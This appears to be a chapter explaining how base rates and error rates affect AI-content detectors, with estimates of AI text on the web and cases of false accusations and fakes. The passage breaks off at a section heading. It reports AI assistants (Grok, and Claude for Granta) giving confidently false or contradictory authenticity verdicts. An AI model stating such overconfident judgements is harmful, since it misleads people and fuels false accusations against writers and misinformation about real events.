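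The researchers also repeated their calculation 10,000 times with resampled papers and error rates to see how much the answer could vary. If a detector flags 15 of 100 essays in a single class, the underlying flag rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 23%. Even if the instructor knew that the detector flags exactly 90% of inauthentic essays and 1% of authentic ones, the prevalence could be anywhere from about 9% to 25%. Pooling several classes would narrow this range.

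Sensitivity is often the hardest input to get. Elazar and Antoniak (2026), in *LLM-Generated or Human-Written?*, estimated how many scientific preprints were written by language models. They took the false-positive rate from papers dated 2020 to 2022 and assumed that the detector missed nothing, so their estimate is too low if it missed any. With a flag rate of 15% and a false-positive rate of 1%, their assumption gives a prevalence of 14.1%. If disguise tools had cut the detector's sensitivity to 50%, the true figure would be 28.6%.

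### How much of the web is AI-generated?

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) made this kind of correction on a much larger scale in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*. They sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web that the public archive Common Crawl took between January 2019 and August 2026. They left out pages with fewer than 500 characters of text, and counted a page as AI-generated if AI had written or edited it. They scored every page with an open version of Pangram's detector, and also scored the pages containing English with Binoculars, a detector that works on a different principle.

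The 30 snapshots from before 2022, like an instructor's archive of old homework, could be used to measure how often the detectors flagged human writing. Visokay and colleagues had set the detectors' thresholds to flag 1% of the human texts in benchmarks. But on the old web pages, the open Pangram detector flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the bilingual ones.

Early AI-generated text could explain some of these flags. To test this, the researchers ran Pangram's commercial detector on 20,100 of the old pages. It flagged two, neither of them among the 1,593 that the open version had flagged, so nearly all of the open version's flags were probably false. Those flags also tended to cluster on the same websites, which suggests that the open version was reacting to page templates.

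To measure sensitivity, the researchers needed texts they knew were AI-generated. The open detector caught about 72.5% of fully AI-generated English texts, but only 36.3% of those in other languages. They excluded texts from the collection used to train the detector. Including them would have raised the English figure to 89.9% and made the prevalence estimates about a fifth too low.

Because the error rates varied so much, the researchers built a statistical model that estimated prevalence and error rates together for different kinds of page, instead of using a single formula for the whole web. They then weighted each kind by its share of the web. The table gives some of their estimates for August 2026.

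| Pages | Estimated share AI-generated |
|---|---|
| All | 23.6% |
| English only | 32.8% |
| No English | 17.0% |
| .com | 29.5% |
| .org | 14.6% |
| .edu | 6.1% |
| .gov | 5.8% |

The model puts the overall figure between 22.9% and 24.4%, but this range is too narrow because it leaves out uncertainty about the model's assumptions. The biggest assumption is about how the detectors' error rates have changed. A rising flag rate could mean that more pages are AI-generated, or that the detector now wrongly flags more human ones. No recent pages are reliably known to be human, so the data can't fully separate these explanations. The researchers let the error rates change once, after 2021. When they allowed no change, the estimate rose to 27.7%, though that version fitted the data much worse. When they let the false-positive rate drift gradually in a smaller pilot, the estimate fell to between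 9% and 22%, depending on how much drift they allowed.

The two detectors also disagree, which is another reason for caution. Binoculars caught between 34% and 73% of the AI-generated texts, depending on the benchmark, but flagged only 8% to 13% of the recent pages that the open Pangram detector flagged. Binoculars may miss far more AI text on real websites than in benchmarks, which is the explanation used in the model. But more of the Pangram flags may also be wrong than the model implies. "About a quarter" is a reasonable best guess for the whole web, but the estimate is not precise to a decimal place.

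In *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, a 2026 study for the Pew Research Center, Bestvater, Smith and colleagues used the same open detector and got a much lower figure. It flagged 10% of 10,000 English-language pages from July 2026, a rate they did not correct for errors. Visokay and colleagues calculate that their own setup would flag roughly 13% to 19% of English pages if they included the pages they had left out, which is closer to Pew's figure but still higher. The two teams also set the detector's threshold differently. According to Pew's methodology, its version flagged only about 1% of pages from before ChatGPT.

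### Choosing the right population

Bestvater and colleagues also found that more than a third of pages published since ChatGPT's release were flagged, but only about 1% of .edu and .gov pages were. Someone looking for a base rate of AI writing online could therefore choose 1%, 10% or 35% from the same study. The highest figure is uncertain because only 10% to 15% of pages had a publication date, and those pages aren't a random sample.

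None of these figures is a good prior for the biology instructor, because a university's web pages aren't homework. Essays from master's applications are closer, and Pangram's strict label flagged 23% of those submitted in 2025 and almost none of those from before ChatGPT. The instructor's students may use AI more or less than those applicants did, but an estimate of 1% could easily be far too low.

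For someone checking a war photo, the right population is the photos that people like them decide to check, rather than all war photos or all photos online. How people choose what to check can greatly change the base rate, and *Fact-check?* (Wack and Warren, 2026) found this for the truth of claims. The paper studied posts on X from January and February 2026 that users had asked Grok to verify. Of the 19,042 posts that Grok judged either "true" or "false", it judged 51.4% "true". Professional fact-checkers choose their own claims, and only 8% of the verdicts from 39 fact-checking organisations were "true". But at Wisconsin Watch, which answers readers' questions, the figure was 73.7%.

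Grok's 51.4% is an uncorrected verdict rate, much like Pew's 10%. Wack and Warren compared a sample of Grok's verdicts with those of another AI service, Perplexity, which agreed with 84% of the "true" verdicts and 80% of the "false" ones that it could resolve. This agreement is some evidence that the verdicts are accurate, though the two services could make the same mistakes. The 51.4% also can't be converted into a prevalence of AI-generated images, because only about 5% of the answered questions concerned whether an image or video was authentic, and a real photo can illustrate a false claim.

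The Reddit community r/RealOrAI comes closer to what a picture editor needs. Members post pictures, videos and audio and ask each other whether they are AI-generated. Elmas (2026), in *Humans Cannot Detect AI-Generated Media But Communities May — For Now*, examined posts in which the submitter already knew the answer and was testing the others. Of the 329 with a verified answer, 139 (42%) were AI-generated. But people setting a puzzle choose items that might fool others, and nearly two-thirds of the puzzle posts had no verified answer. The AI-generated share could be quite different among posts from people who didn't know the answer.

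A 50:50 benchmark is no better as a prior, because the people who built it chose its prevalence. When no suitable figure exists, the editor can try several plausible ones. If a flag has a likelihood ratio of 194, it gives a probability of 96% from a prior of 10% and 99.5% from a prior of 50%, so the choice of prior hardly matters. If the likelihood ratio is 3, the same priors give 25% and 75%, so the answer depends heavily on the editor's guess about prevalence.

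Selection can also change a tool's error rates. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected items that people had flagged as possibly manipulated, many submitted to a free checking service used by journalists. Users often submitted items they could not easily classify themselves, so both the real and the fake ones were probably harder than usual. The open-source detectors in the study had done very well on older benchmarks, but on this collection even the best ranked a fake above a real item only 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The fakes were also newer than those in the benchmarks, so the study can't show how much of the decline came from selection. But anyone who adjusts the prior because an item looks suspicious should also look for error rates measured on suspicious items.

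### Counting the same clue twice

An instructor often runs an essay through a detector because something about it already seems odd. In the case Schnell describes, the paragraphs are perhaps a little too orderly. If the instructor raises the prior for this reason, and the detector then flags the essay partly for that orderliness, the same feature is counted twice.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose 10% of essays are AI-generated, and 80% of the AI essays but only 20% of the human ones are unusually orderly. Orderliness has a likelihood ratio of 4, so it raises the probability that an essay is AI-generated from 10% to 31%. Now suppose a detector with a sensitivity of 95% and an overall false-positive rate of 5% flags an orderly essay. Multiplying the odds by the detector's usual likelihood ratio of 19 gives a probability of 89%.

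But suppose the detector wrongly flags 20% of orderly human essays and only 1.25% of the rest, which still averages 5%. For an orderly essay, a flag then has a likelihood ratio of 0.95 / 0.20, or 4.75. Out of 10,000 essays, the detector flags 760 orderly AI essays and 360 orderly human ones, so the probability that a flagged orderly essay is AI-written is 68%. The instructor who reached 89% overlooked that the detector wrongly flags orderly human essays more often than other human essays.

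The instructor can avoid this by setting the prior before reading the essay, using only what is known about the class, or by using a prior for suspicious-looking essays together with the detector's error rates on such essays. Visokay and colleagues faced a similar problem with Pangram's commercial detector. In one benchmark, it missed 36% of the AI texts that the open version missed, but only 4% of those that the open version caught. They left the commercial detector out of their prevalence estimate because treating the two versions as independent would have counted much of the same evidence twice.

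### Adjusting a score to a new prevalence

Many detectors return a score, which contains more information than a flag. Suppose the score is calibrated on a test collection, so that 98% of its items with a score of 0.98 are AI-generated. *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) explains how to convert such a score for a population with a different prevalence.

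The odds implied by the score are score / (1 − score). By Bayes' rule, these equal the prior odds in the test collection multiplied by the likelihood ratio of the item's content. Dividing by the old prior odds leaves the likelihood ratio, and multiplying by the new prior odds gives the corrected odds:

corrected odds = [score / (1 − score)] × [new prior odds / old prior odds]

In a balanced collection, the old prior odds are 1, and a score of 0.98 implies odds of 49. At 5% prevalence, the new prior odds are 1/19, so the corrected odds are 49/19, or about 2.6, a probability of 72%. At 1% prevalence, the probability is 33%, as in the classroom example at the start. The table applies the same correction to other scores.

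| Score on a balanced test | 1% prevalence | 5% prevalence | 20% prevalence | 90% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.02% | 0.1% | 0.5% | 16% |
| 0.90 | 8% | 32% | 69% | 99% |
| 0.98 | 33% | 72% | 92% | 99.8% |
| 0.999 | 91% | 98% | 99.6% | 99.99% |

The top row matters most to a reader who checks only dubious pictures. If nine in ten of them are AI-generated, a picture with a score of 0.02 still has a 16% chance of being AI-generated.

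Saerens and colleagues give a method for estimating an unknown new prevalence from the scores of the new items. They start with the old prevalence, correct every score, and take the average of the corrected scores as a new estimate. They then correct the original scores again with this estimate, and repeat until it stops changing. If most of the new items have low scores, each round lowers the estimate, which lowers the corrected scores.

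They tested this with a neural network trained on equal numbers of two artificial classes. When one class actually made up 10% of the new data, their method estimated 14.7% on average, compared with 18.1% for a method that, with two classes, amounts to the Rogan–Gladen formula. Correcting the scores with their estimate raised the network's accuracy from 90.1% to 93.6%, close to the 94.0% it reached with the true prevalence. Both methods' estimates were too high, shifted towards the 50% in the training data. If the same happens with AI text, an instructor with few AI essays will get an estimate that is too high and trust flags too much.

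### When more than the prevalence has changed

Saerens and colleagues' correction assumes that only the prevalence has changed. The AI-generated essays in the class must resemble the AI-generated essays in the test collection, and the human essays must resemble the human ones there. The original scores must also be calibrated. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) defines calibration strictly, requiring the stated probability to equal the true one for every category.

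Image detectors often break this assumption. *Your AI-Generated Image Detector Can Secretly Achieve SOTA Accuracy, If Calibrated* (2026) found that detectors can lean heavily towards one answer on new data even when real and fake images are equally common. It attributes the lean to changes in the images within each class as well as changes in prevalence, and proposes adding a single learned constant to the detector's score. Saerens and colleagues' correction also adds a constant when the score is expressed as log odds, but they calculate it from the prevalences alone, so it can't compensate for real photos that now look different.

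Zhou and Wang (2026), in *When EER Hides Deployment Failure*, tested a leading detector of fake speech. On recordings like those in its training data, they found a threshold at which it rejected 0.21% of genuine speech and accepted 0.21% of fake speech. They then ran it with the same threshold on 31,779 recordings from a collection called In-the-Wild, and it rejected 78.7% of the genuine speech as fake.

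A change in prevalence can't explain this, because the false-positive rate is calculated only from genuine recordings. The genuine recordings must have differed in some way that lowered their scores. The detector still caught 99.7% of the fakes, but the likelihood ratio of a flag had fallen from about 475 to 1.3. At a prevalence of 5%, someone relying on the old error rates would think a flagged recording was 96% likely to be fake, when the real figure was about 6%.

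The Rogan–Gladen formula would have failed as well. The detector flagged about 87% of the In-the-Wild recordings, and with the old error rates the formula gives an estimated prevalence of 87%, but 37% were fake. Someone watching only the flag rate would have wrongly reported a surge in deepfakes.

The detector could still distinguish genuine from fake recordings, and at the best possible threshold it would have made each kind of error 11.2% of the time. But finding that threshold takes labelled recordings, so Zhou and Wang tried seven corrections that need no labels for the new recordings. The most successful one on In-the-Wild labelled the quarter of recordings that scored as most likely genuine as genuine and the quarter that scored as most likely fake as fake, then refitted the detector's scores to those labels. This reduced the share of genuine speech that the detector rejected from 78.7%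 to 47.3%.

On another collection, where 96% of the recordings were fake, the same correction raised the share of fakes the detector accepted from 0.2% to 100%. Nearly all of the recordings in its "genuine" quarter must have been fake. Zhou and Wang tested only one detector, and others may fail less badly, but the result is a reason for the instructor to check some local essays of known origin before applying any correction.

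### Clean results when fakes become common

Clean results become less reliable as fakes become more common, especially when the tool misses most of them. Suppose a tool never flags a real photo but catches only 20% of fakes. A clean result has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, because the tool clears 80% of fakes and all real photos. If a photo has a 50% chance of being authentic beforehand, a clean result raises that chance only to 56%.

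A clean result from this tool is right 83% of the time if 20% of the photos are fake, but only 24% of the time if 80% are fake, even though the tool hasn't changed. Its users may have learned to trust it because its flags are always right.

The flag rate also understates how common fakes have become. When the share of fakes rises from 20% to 80%, the tool's flag rate rises only from 4% to 16%. Dividing the flag rate by the sensitivity gives the true share, but this requires knowing that the sensitivity is 20%.

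### Signs that prevalence has moved

An instructor or newsroom that regularly uses a tool should record its flag rate, version and threshold. Several changes could mean that prevalence has changed, but each has another possible explanation.

| What changes | What it may mean | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|
| The flag rate rises while the tool stays the same | AI-generated items are more common | The tool now flags more authentic items |
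| The whole distribution of scores shifts | Prevalence has changed | The items are now shorter, compressed or on another subject |
| Investigations clear more of the flagged items | AI-generated items are rarer | The false-positive rate has risen |
| Random checks find more AI among unflagged items | AI-generated items are more common | A new generator is harder to detect |
| A new chatbot, assignment or war changes what people submit | Prevalence has changed | The error rates have changed as well |

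Saerens and colleagues provide a statistical test for a shift in the scores. In their simulation, it detected every change in prevalence and gave no false alarms when the prevalence stayed at 50%. But the test assumes that nothing else has changed, so it could show a statistically significant change in prevalence when students had only begun to write shorter essays.

Rerunning the tool on a fixed archive of authentic items helps separate these explanations. If it flags more of the archive than before, an update has changed the tool. If it flags the same number, the tool is probably unchanged, but current students may still write differently from those whose work is in the archive. A few recent essays written under supervision would help check for that.

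A growing feeling that everything is fake is not good evidence that prevalence has risen. On r/RealOrAI, the odds that the community would mistake a real item for AI rose by about 16% a month over the year Elmas studied. The community also seemed to get better at recognising AI-generated items, so its overall accuracy did not change significantly. In signal detection terms, its criterion moved towards "AI" while its skill stayed much the same.

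### Why flagged items are not enough

Most people investigate only the items that a tool flags. They learn how often the flags are right, but not how many AI-generated items the tool missed. Suppose a newsroom receives 1,000 pictures, of which 200 are fake, and uses a tool that catches 20% of fakes and never flags a real photo. Its staff investigate all 40 flags and confirm every one. Judging by their records, the tool is perfect and the prevalence is 4%, but 160 fakes went unnoticed.

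*Catching One in Five* (2026) describes an extreme case from another field, in which an AI judge checked the conversations of customer-facing AI agents for defects. The judge caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect present, and in one batch it reported none. The Rogan–Gladen formula can't recover the missed defects when the judge flags nothing. The researchers estimate that if the judge had reported a defect in 10% of cases, the true share would have been between 29% and 56%. They call this an order-of-magnitude illustration because they had measured the judge's sensitivity on kinds of defect, not on individual replies.

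The newsroom can find its missing fakes by also investigating a random sample of the pictures that the tool did not flag. Of the 960 unflagged pictures, 160 are fake, so a sample of 100 should contain about 17. The staff can then calculate the prevalence without using anyone else's error rates:

prevalence = share flagged × share of flagged items that are AI-generated + share unflagged × share of unflagged items that are AI-generated

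Here that is 4% × 100% + 96% × 17%, or about 20%. The sample has to be random, because choosing the unflagged pictures that look most suspicious would make the estimate too high. It also has to be reasonably large, because even if 100 unflagged pictures all turned out to be authentic, up to about 3% of the rest could still be fake, or nearly 30 pictures in this newsroom.

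## What false accusations and false reassurance cost

The biology instructor can use error rates and an estimate of prevalence to work out how many mistakes of each kind to expect. But the harm each mistake does depends on what happens to the people affected and whether anyone can put things right afterwards.

### Students accused on a score

Vanderbilt University switched off Turnitin's AI detector in August 2023. In explaining the decision, it noted that it had submitted 75,000 papers to Turnitin in 2022. If the detector had been running that year with the 1% false-positive rate Turnitin claimed, it could have wrongly flagged about 750 of them.

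That figure is slightly too high, because a false-positive rate applies only to papers that students wrote themselves. If AI had written a tenth of the papers, the detector would have wrongly flagged 675. A high positive predictive value can hide these false accusations. If the detector also caught 85% of the 7,500 AI papers, about 90% of its flags would be right, but 675 honest papers a year would still be under suspicion. At the 0.01% false-positive rate that the best tools of late 2026 achieve on older English text, there would be about seven.

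What happens to those students depends on the university. *University wrongly accuses students of using artificial intelligence to cheat* (Bergin, 2025) reports that Australian Catholic University (ACU) registered nearly 6,000 cases of alleged misconduct in 2024, about 90% of them related to AI. The numbers come from internal documents, and the university calls them "substantially overstated". It says it dismissed about a quarter of all referrals, and immediately dismissed any case in which Turnitin's score was the only evidence. Emails and documents obtained by the Australian broadcaster ABC indicate that ACU regularly relied on the score alone. Nobody outside ACU knows how many accused students were innocent, because a dismissal may only mean that the evidence was weak, and a finding of guilt may rest on the same unreliable score.

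One nursing student was applying for graduate jobs when ACU accused her. The university took six months to clear her, during which her transcript read "results withheld". She believes this is partly why she missed out on a graduate position. A paramedic student, whose essay the detector had scored at 84%, handed over dozens of pages of evidence. Integrity officers also asked students for their internet search histories, which ACU says it no longer does. The university dropped the detector in March 2025, after knowing about problems with it for more than a year.

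An investigation can be harmful even if it ends well. UTS's *Students experience extreme anxiety when accused of academic misconduct* (2026) describes a survey of 22 Australian students whose universities had investigated them for misconduct of any kind. More than half reported extremely severe anxiety during the process, and only three reported normal levels of depression, anxiety and stress. The researchers are confident that the allegations were the most likely cause. That is plausible, but the sample is too small to show how common such distress is. The students were also reporting from memory, and nobody had measured their anxiety before the investigations.

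Courts can undo a finding, though slowly. In November 2024 a professor at Adelphi University in New York accused Orion Newby, a first-year student with autism, of using AI for an essay that Turnitin had scored at 100%. Newby's parents ran the essay through two other detectors, and both gave it a 0% chance of being AI-written. The only sanction was a plagiarism workshop, but his parents hired a lawyer after learning that a second offence could mean expulsion, according to CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins*. In January 2026, fourteen months after the accusation, Justice Marber annulled the finding and ordered the university to expunge it (*Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ*).

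Marber's ruling rests on weaknesses in the university's case and procedure. The professor had sent an email that undermined the accusation, the university had ignored the parents' detector results, and the official who issued the decision also handled the appeal. The ruling does not decide who wrote the essay, although CBS reported that the court had found Newby did not use AI. The order cleared Newby's record but did not grant the repayment of tuition and costs that the student had also requested.

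Students in England and Wales can complain to an ombudsman, the Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA). One case in the OIA's *AI and academic misconduct* concerns a student with autism who received a mark of zero. Detection software had flagged an earlier essay by the student, and the university had accepted that the student wrote it without AI. The OIA upheld the student's complaint, partly because the disciplinary panel had not properly considered the student's planning and notes. The university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

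If a detector wrongly flags a student because of how they write, it will keep flagging that student's work. An instructor who treats a second flag as independent evidence will become more certain of a false accusation.

Students working in a second language also appear often in the OIA's published cases. The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student who had used Grammarly, a writing assistant, believing the rules allowed it. *Catching the wrong students* (Aformeziem, 2026) describes another case, in which a student told a panel about using Google to find synonyms and the panel recorded this as an admission of using AI to paraphrase. The OIA's *Casework note* says the number of complaints about AI remains low. This may be because universities seldom get these cases wrong, or because few students have the energy to take a case to the OIA.

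A successful complaint doesn't always mean that the student was innocent. One postgraduate's essay cited sources that did not exist, and the student blamed poor record-keeping. The OIA was concerned that the university had not shown how it weighed the student's explanation and earlier drafts, and the university agreed to reconsider.

An innocent student's chance of being cleared can depend on the records they kept. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* mentions an American law student who had worked on a brief for eight weeks and could produce extensive documentation and instructor feedback. The school dismissed the case against the student. Someone who wrote an honest essay in one evening may have no comparable evidence.

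### Writers and the prize story that Granta gave to Claude

A freelance writer usually has no panel to appeal to. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter whose prospective client emailed her that several detectors had flagged a writing sample. The client hired somebody else, but told NPR that the choice was based on experience and fit. McGraw now avoids certain words and em dashes, and sometimes leaves out commas in the hope of looking more human.

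Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine *Clarkesworld*, thinks detectors could help overwhelmed editors who check the results. He told NPR, however, that submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". Rejecting work without an accusation protects a writer's reputation, but an honest writer whose work was wrongly flagged may never learn of the mistake or be able to contest it.

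Jamir Nazir, a writer from Trinidad, faced public accusations of using AI after Granta published his story "The Serpent in the Grove", the Caribbean winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize, in May 2026. Readers thought its style resembled AI writing, and many shared results from detectors. Lit Hub reported "strong evidence" against the story in *A prize-winning story published in Granta was (very likely) written by AI*. Kejera (2026) recounts in *Write Me a Commonwealth Story* that somebody also ran every winning story since 2012 through the detector Pangram, which reported at least some AI use in Nazir's story and those of two other writers.

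Granta's publisher, Sigrid Rausing, then reported that the magazine had asked Claude about the story, and that Claude had concluded it was "almost certainly not produced unaided by a human". Claude added that a few unusually specific passages did not fit the pattern and might be a human core. Rausing (2026) wrote that the judges might have rewarded "AI plagiarism", but also that Claude's critique might reflect its own bias, and that "perhaps we never will know".

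The Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, looked for other evidence. It talked to all the regional winners about how they had worked, examined drafts, notes and time-stamped documents, and consulted the judges. On June 22 it said it was satisfied that nobody had used AI to write the winning stories, according to Brittle Paper's *Commonwealth Short Story Prize Clears Regional Winners of AI Use* (2026). Nazir later won the overall prize, which drew 7,806 entries, as Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026) reports.

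Drafts can't completely rule out AI use, and the foundation had an interest in clearing its own winners. But its evidence was much better than a judgement of style by a reader, a detector or Claude. If the foundation is right, Claude's "almost certainly" was a confident false accusation. Desai and colleagues defend Granta's method of asking an AI assistant, but the accuracy of later models doesn't make Claude's answer correct.

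Some of the damage outlasted the review. Granta ended a partnership of more than a decade, so future winners, whom nobody has accused of anything, will lose a prestigious place to publish.

In November the Caine Prize for African Writing cleared its winner, the Zimbabwean author Simbarashe Kundizeza, after an article in The Atlantic raised allegations of AI use. Mutsaka (2026), in *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations*, reports that some people on social media asked whether such accusations unfairly target Black authors. Answering that would require false-positive rates for fiction from different countries and a record of whose work people choose to check, because a few prominent cases aren't enough.

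### A real video of a living prime minister

Falsely calling a video fake can mislead millions of people about an event. Rumours that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died began to spread in the second week of the Iran war. Tuquero (2026) reports in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media* that the phrase "Netanyahu is dead" appeared 218,580 times on six platforms between March 9 and 17, 2026. Viewers of a March 12 press conference thought they saw six fingers on one of Netanyahu's hands. According to Chopra (2026), in *What's real anymore?*, forensic researchers explained that light on the palm had created the illusion, but one post about the finger drew nearly five million views.

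On March 15 Netanyahu posted a video from a café in which he held up both hands to show five fingers on each. Hive's detector scored the video as 96.9% likely to be AI-generated. Grok told one user that it was "100 per cent sure" the video was a deepfake, the Indian broadcaster NDTV reported. The error also reached a public database of AI incidents, where an AI-written summary in OECD's *Suspected AI-Generated Video of Israeli PM Netanyahu Sparks Misinformation Concerns* (2026) listed the café video among suspected deepfakes.

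Fact-checkers established that the video was real mostly from evidence outside the video. The café had posted its own pictures of the visit, and the beams and shelves in the video matched those in footage of the café from 2025. GetReal Security, a deepfake detection company, found no sign of AI in the video's images or sound.

The rumour was already about six days old when Hive's score gave its believers an impressive number to share. Detectors often disagree, so someone who wants a flag can easily try several and post the result they want. In the test by Blachez and colleagues, the five detectors disagreed on 35 of the 45 images. Tal Hagin, an information warfare analyst, told the Indian fact-checking site BOOM that people were starting with a conclusion and then looking for evidence to fit it.

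Netanyahu could respond with another video, this one with the US ambassador, and some viewers then began comparing the shape of his ears with older pictures. The people who dug the graves in Minab had no comparable way to prove that a photograph of them was real. "Verifying everything is incredibly exhausting, and not everyone can afford doing it," researcher Alberto Fittarelli says in Citizen Lab's *Netanyahu Posts ‘Proof of Life’ Video* (2026).

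### The liar's dividend

Netanyahu wanted people to believe the video, but someone embarrassed by a genuine recording wants people to think it is fake, and can exploit the same doubts. The legal scholars Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron called this advantage the *liar's dividend* in their 2019 article *Deep Fakes*. As people learn that convincing fakes exist, a liar can more plausibly dismiss real evidence as fake. Chesney and Citron pointed out that teaching the public about deepfakes therefore increases the dividend. In Bayesian terms, each warning raises viewers' prior probability that a damaging video is fake, and a liar may need only enough doubt to avoid the consequences.

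Tesla's lawyers made a similar argument in 2023, in *Huang v. Tesla*, a lawsuit over a fatal crash. The family's lawyers wanted to question Elon Musk about recorded statements on the safety of Tesla's driver-assistance system. Tesla responded that it couldn't vouch for the recordings because Musk, like other famous people, was often the subject of deepfakes. The judge called this argument "deeply troubling" because it would let any famous person disown what they had said in public.

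In *The Liar's Dividend*, published in the *American Political Science Review*, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno ran five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults to test whether the tactic works on voters. Participants read a report or watched a video about a real politician's misbehaviour. Some then read an invented response in which the politician falsely dismissed the story as misinformation. In one version, the politician stressed that nobody can tell what is true any more. In another, the politician blamed opponents and appealed to supporters for loyalty.

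Both versions increased support for the politician when the scandal was reported in text, including among people from the other party. They also worked better than an apology or silence. They had little effect when the scandal was shown on video. Neither version reduced people's general trust in the media.

The result for video is reassuring, but it comes from a time when few people had seen a convincing AI-generated video of a public figure. Viewers who now doubt whether a video of a prime minister is real may be easier to persuade that a real one is fake. The experiments also tested only a politician's own claim, without supporting evidence. A politician who could cite a detector's figure of 96.9% would appear to have independent support, and the experiments didn't measure how much that would add.

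### Fakes that people took for real

The harm from false reassurance is often harder to trace, because nobody knows what each reader did after believing a fake. In June 2025 an AI-generated video of a bombed airport received almost 7 million views on X, and hundreds of users asked Grok whether it was real. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab tabulated more than 300 of the replies. Michigan Public (2025) reported that some replies posted minutes apart contradicted each other. Grok wrote in one that the video "likely shows real damage" and in another that it was "likely not authentic".

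A correction can arrive after most viewers have already seen the content. Chopra describes an AI video of Dubai's Burj Khalifa skyscraper collapsing that had 10 million views after 20 hours and still carried no warning. X users attached a note a few hours later, when the video had passed 12 million views. View counts don't show how many people were fooled.

Fakes can also damage the case for something true. After the strike on the school in Minab, an official Iranian account posted a picture of a child's bloodstained backpack, which the news agency AFP found was very likely AI-generated. The strike had killed real children, but anyone who wanted to deny that could now point to a fake.

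Losses from fraud are easier to count. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup received a message about a secret transaction and suspected a scam. The employee then joined a video call with deepfakes of the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues, and made 15 transfers worth about US$25 million. Fraudsters have also succeeded with voice alone. In 2019 the head of a British energy firm sent them €220,000 after a call from what sounded like the chief executive of its German parent company.

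No detector or assistant had approved either call. The reassurance came from familiar faces and voices, which in Hong Kong overcame a correct suspicion. A tool that labelled such a video real would be dangerous because people consult it just when they are hesitating, and it could overcome a correct suspicion in the same way.

### When some items have labels

A tool can also reassure people about items on which it has given no verdict. In the first experiment of *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), with 5,271 participants, Gordon Pennycook, Adam Bear, Evan Collins and David Rand put warnings on some of the false news headlines. The warnings modestly reduced belief in those headlines, but participants rated the headlines without warnings as more accurate than a control group did. Readers apparently took the absence of a warning as a sign that somebody had checked the headline.

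The second experiment asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. The table shows their answers for the false ones.

| What participants saw | False headlines with a warning | False headlines without a warning |
|---|---|---|
| No labels | – | 29.8% |
| Warnings on some false headlines | 16.1% | 36.2% |
| Warnings on some false headlines, and "true" labels on some true ones | 13.7% | 26.9% |

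Warnings on false headlines halved sharing of those headlines but increased sharing of false headlines that had no warning. Adding "true" labels removed this increase, probably because readers then assumed that an unlabeled headline hadn't been checked.

These labels concerned truth, and the effect may be larger or smaller for labels about AI. Pennycook and colleagues also showed that some increase in trust in unlabelled content is rational, but readers may overestimate how many fakes the tool catches. If 20% of photos are fake, and a tool catches a fifth of them and never flags a real photo, an unlabelled photo has an 83% chance of being real. A reader who believes the tool catches 95% of fakes will be about 99% confident that the photo is real.

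### Which mistake is worse?

Desai and colleagues write that in classrooms and book prizes, falsely accusing a human is "far worse" than missing AI text. Many teachers would agree, but missed AI use also harms people. If places on a master's programme are limited, an applicant whose AI-written essay goes unnoticed may take a place from someone who wrote their own, and that person will never find out. Employers who can't tell which graduates did the work may trust the degree less, which hurts honest graduates. A nursing or paramedic student who used AI to avoid learning may later treat patients without the knowledge they need.

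The Authors Guild, an American writers' organisation, warned in May 2026 that undetected AI writing can make readers lose trust in authors and publishers. In the same statement, it compared the use of detectors to witch hunts. In 2023, AI-written stories helped double the number of submissions to *Clarkesworld*, which had to close to submissions for a time, so honest writers couldn't submit either.

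The usual reply is that a false accusation harms one identifiable, innocent person, and that the institution itself inflicts the harm. The harm from an undetected AI-written essay is spread over many people, most of whom lose very little. An instructor may also notice later, for example in an exam, that a student can't do the work, but the nursing student at ACU couldn't get back the six months in which she should have been applying for jobs.

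This argument is good in a classroom where a flag leads to a penalty, but weaker if the flag leads only to a friendly conversation about the essay. It also depends partly on whose harm is visible. A student who faces a panel is easy to notice, but an applicant who loses a place because someone else's AI use was missed is harmed too. And harms that are small for each person can add up if a third of a class cheats. The two errors still aren't equal, but missing AI use does some harm.

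At a payment desk, the argument supports the opposite conclusion, because a missed fake has an identifiable victim and a false alarm usually requires only a phone call to a number the company already has.

| Setting | Usually the worse error | Who pays | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classroom | False accusation, if a penalty follows | The accused student | A university can correct the record, but not lost months or a lost job |
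| Newsroom | Either, depending on the story | Readers, and the people whose suffering others deny or invent | Partly, since a correction reaches only some of the audience |
| Court | Either, depending on whom the evidence helps | The party who wrongly loses, or a defendant who goes to prison | An appeal can reverse a judgment, but not time in prison |
| Payment desk | False reassurance | The company, its bank or a customer | Often not, once fraudsters have moved the money |

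A court can't favor the same error in every case, because the same video might convict one defendant and clear another. Calling a genuine alibi video fake could send an innocent person to prison, and so could accepting a forged confession. In 2025 a California judge threw out a civil case, *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, after finding that the plaintiffs had submitted deepfake video as witness testimony. If the judge had believed it, the defendants would have faced a claim based on invented evidence.

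An editor, unlike a judge at the end of a trial, can hold a picture back without saying whether it is real. The newsroom may lose the story by waiting, and the delay matters more if the picture shows a danger that people nearby need to know about. But the editor can still publish a few hours later, whereas calling a photo of real graves fake gives anyone who wants to deny the deaths a reputable source to quote.

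## Setting the threshold from prevalence and costs

An instructor or editor can calculate how strong the evidence must be before they call an item AI-generated if they have estimated the tool's error rates, the prevalence of AI-generated items, and the harm of a false accusation relative to that of a missed case. They don't need to measure either harm on its own, because the calculation uses only the ratio between them.

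### The break-even probability

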